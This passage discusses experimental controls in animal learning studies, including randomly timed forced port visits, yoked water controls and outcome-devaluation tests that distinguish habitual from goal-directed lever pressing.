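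The forced trips should come at random times, because sending the forager to the port whenever it seems to want water would restore the link between visit and mode that the intervention was supposed to break. They should also be rare, because after many closures the forager may learn that home is sometimes unavailable and go there whenever it can. One or two forced trips per session, separated by many free trips, would reduce this problem. The experimenter can also compare the alternation rate on free trips before and after the forced trips begin.

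A forced port visit gives the forager an extra drink as well as an extra visit. Making the port dry on half of the forced visits would separate their effects, although an unexpectedly dry port might change the forager's beliefs about it. Another control is to give a second forager the same amount of water at the same times, without any forced visits. If its choices change in the same way, the water caused the change.

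Hunger, thirst and illness also affect how much an animal does overall. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes a control for this that used two levers, each producing a different food. The researchers reduced the value of one food by letting the animals eat their fill of it, then tested both levers without giving any food. The animals pressed the lever for that food less than the other. A general loss of appetite or energy should have reduced pressing on both.

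If an animal keeps working after devaluation, the experimenter needs evidence that the outcome lost its value. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, animals kept pressing a lever as if nothing had changed after the researchers paired the food it delivered with illness. But they went to the food tray less often than control animals, so the devaluation had worked and the lever pressing was insensitive to it. Because an action early in a sequence may change only after the animal has tasted the outcome again, the experimenter should also let half of the animals taste it before the test, away from the lever. If pressing falls only in that half, the other animals had not yet learned the outcome's new value, and their persistence is not evidence of habit.
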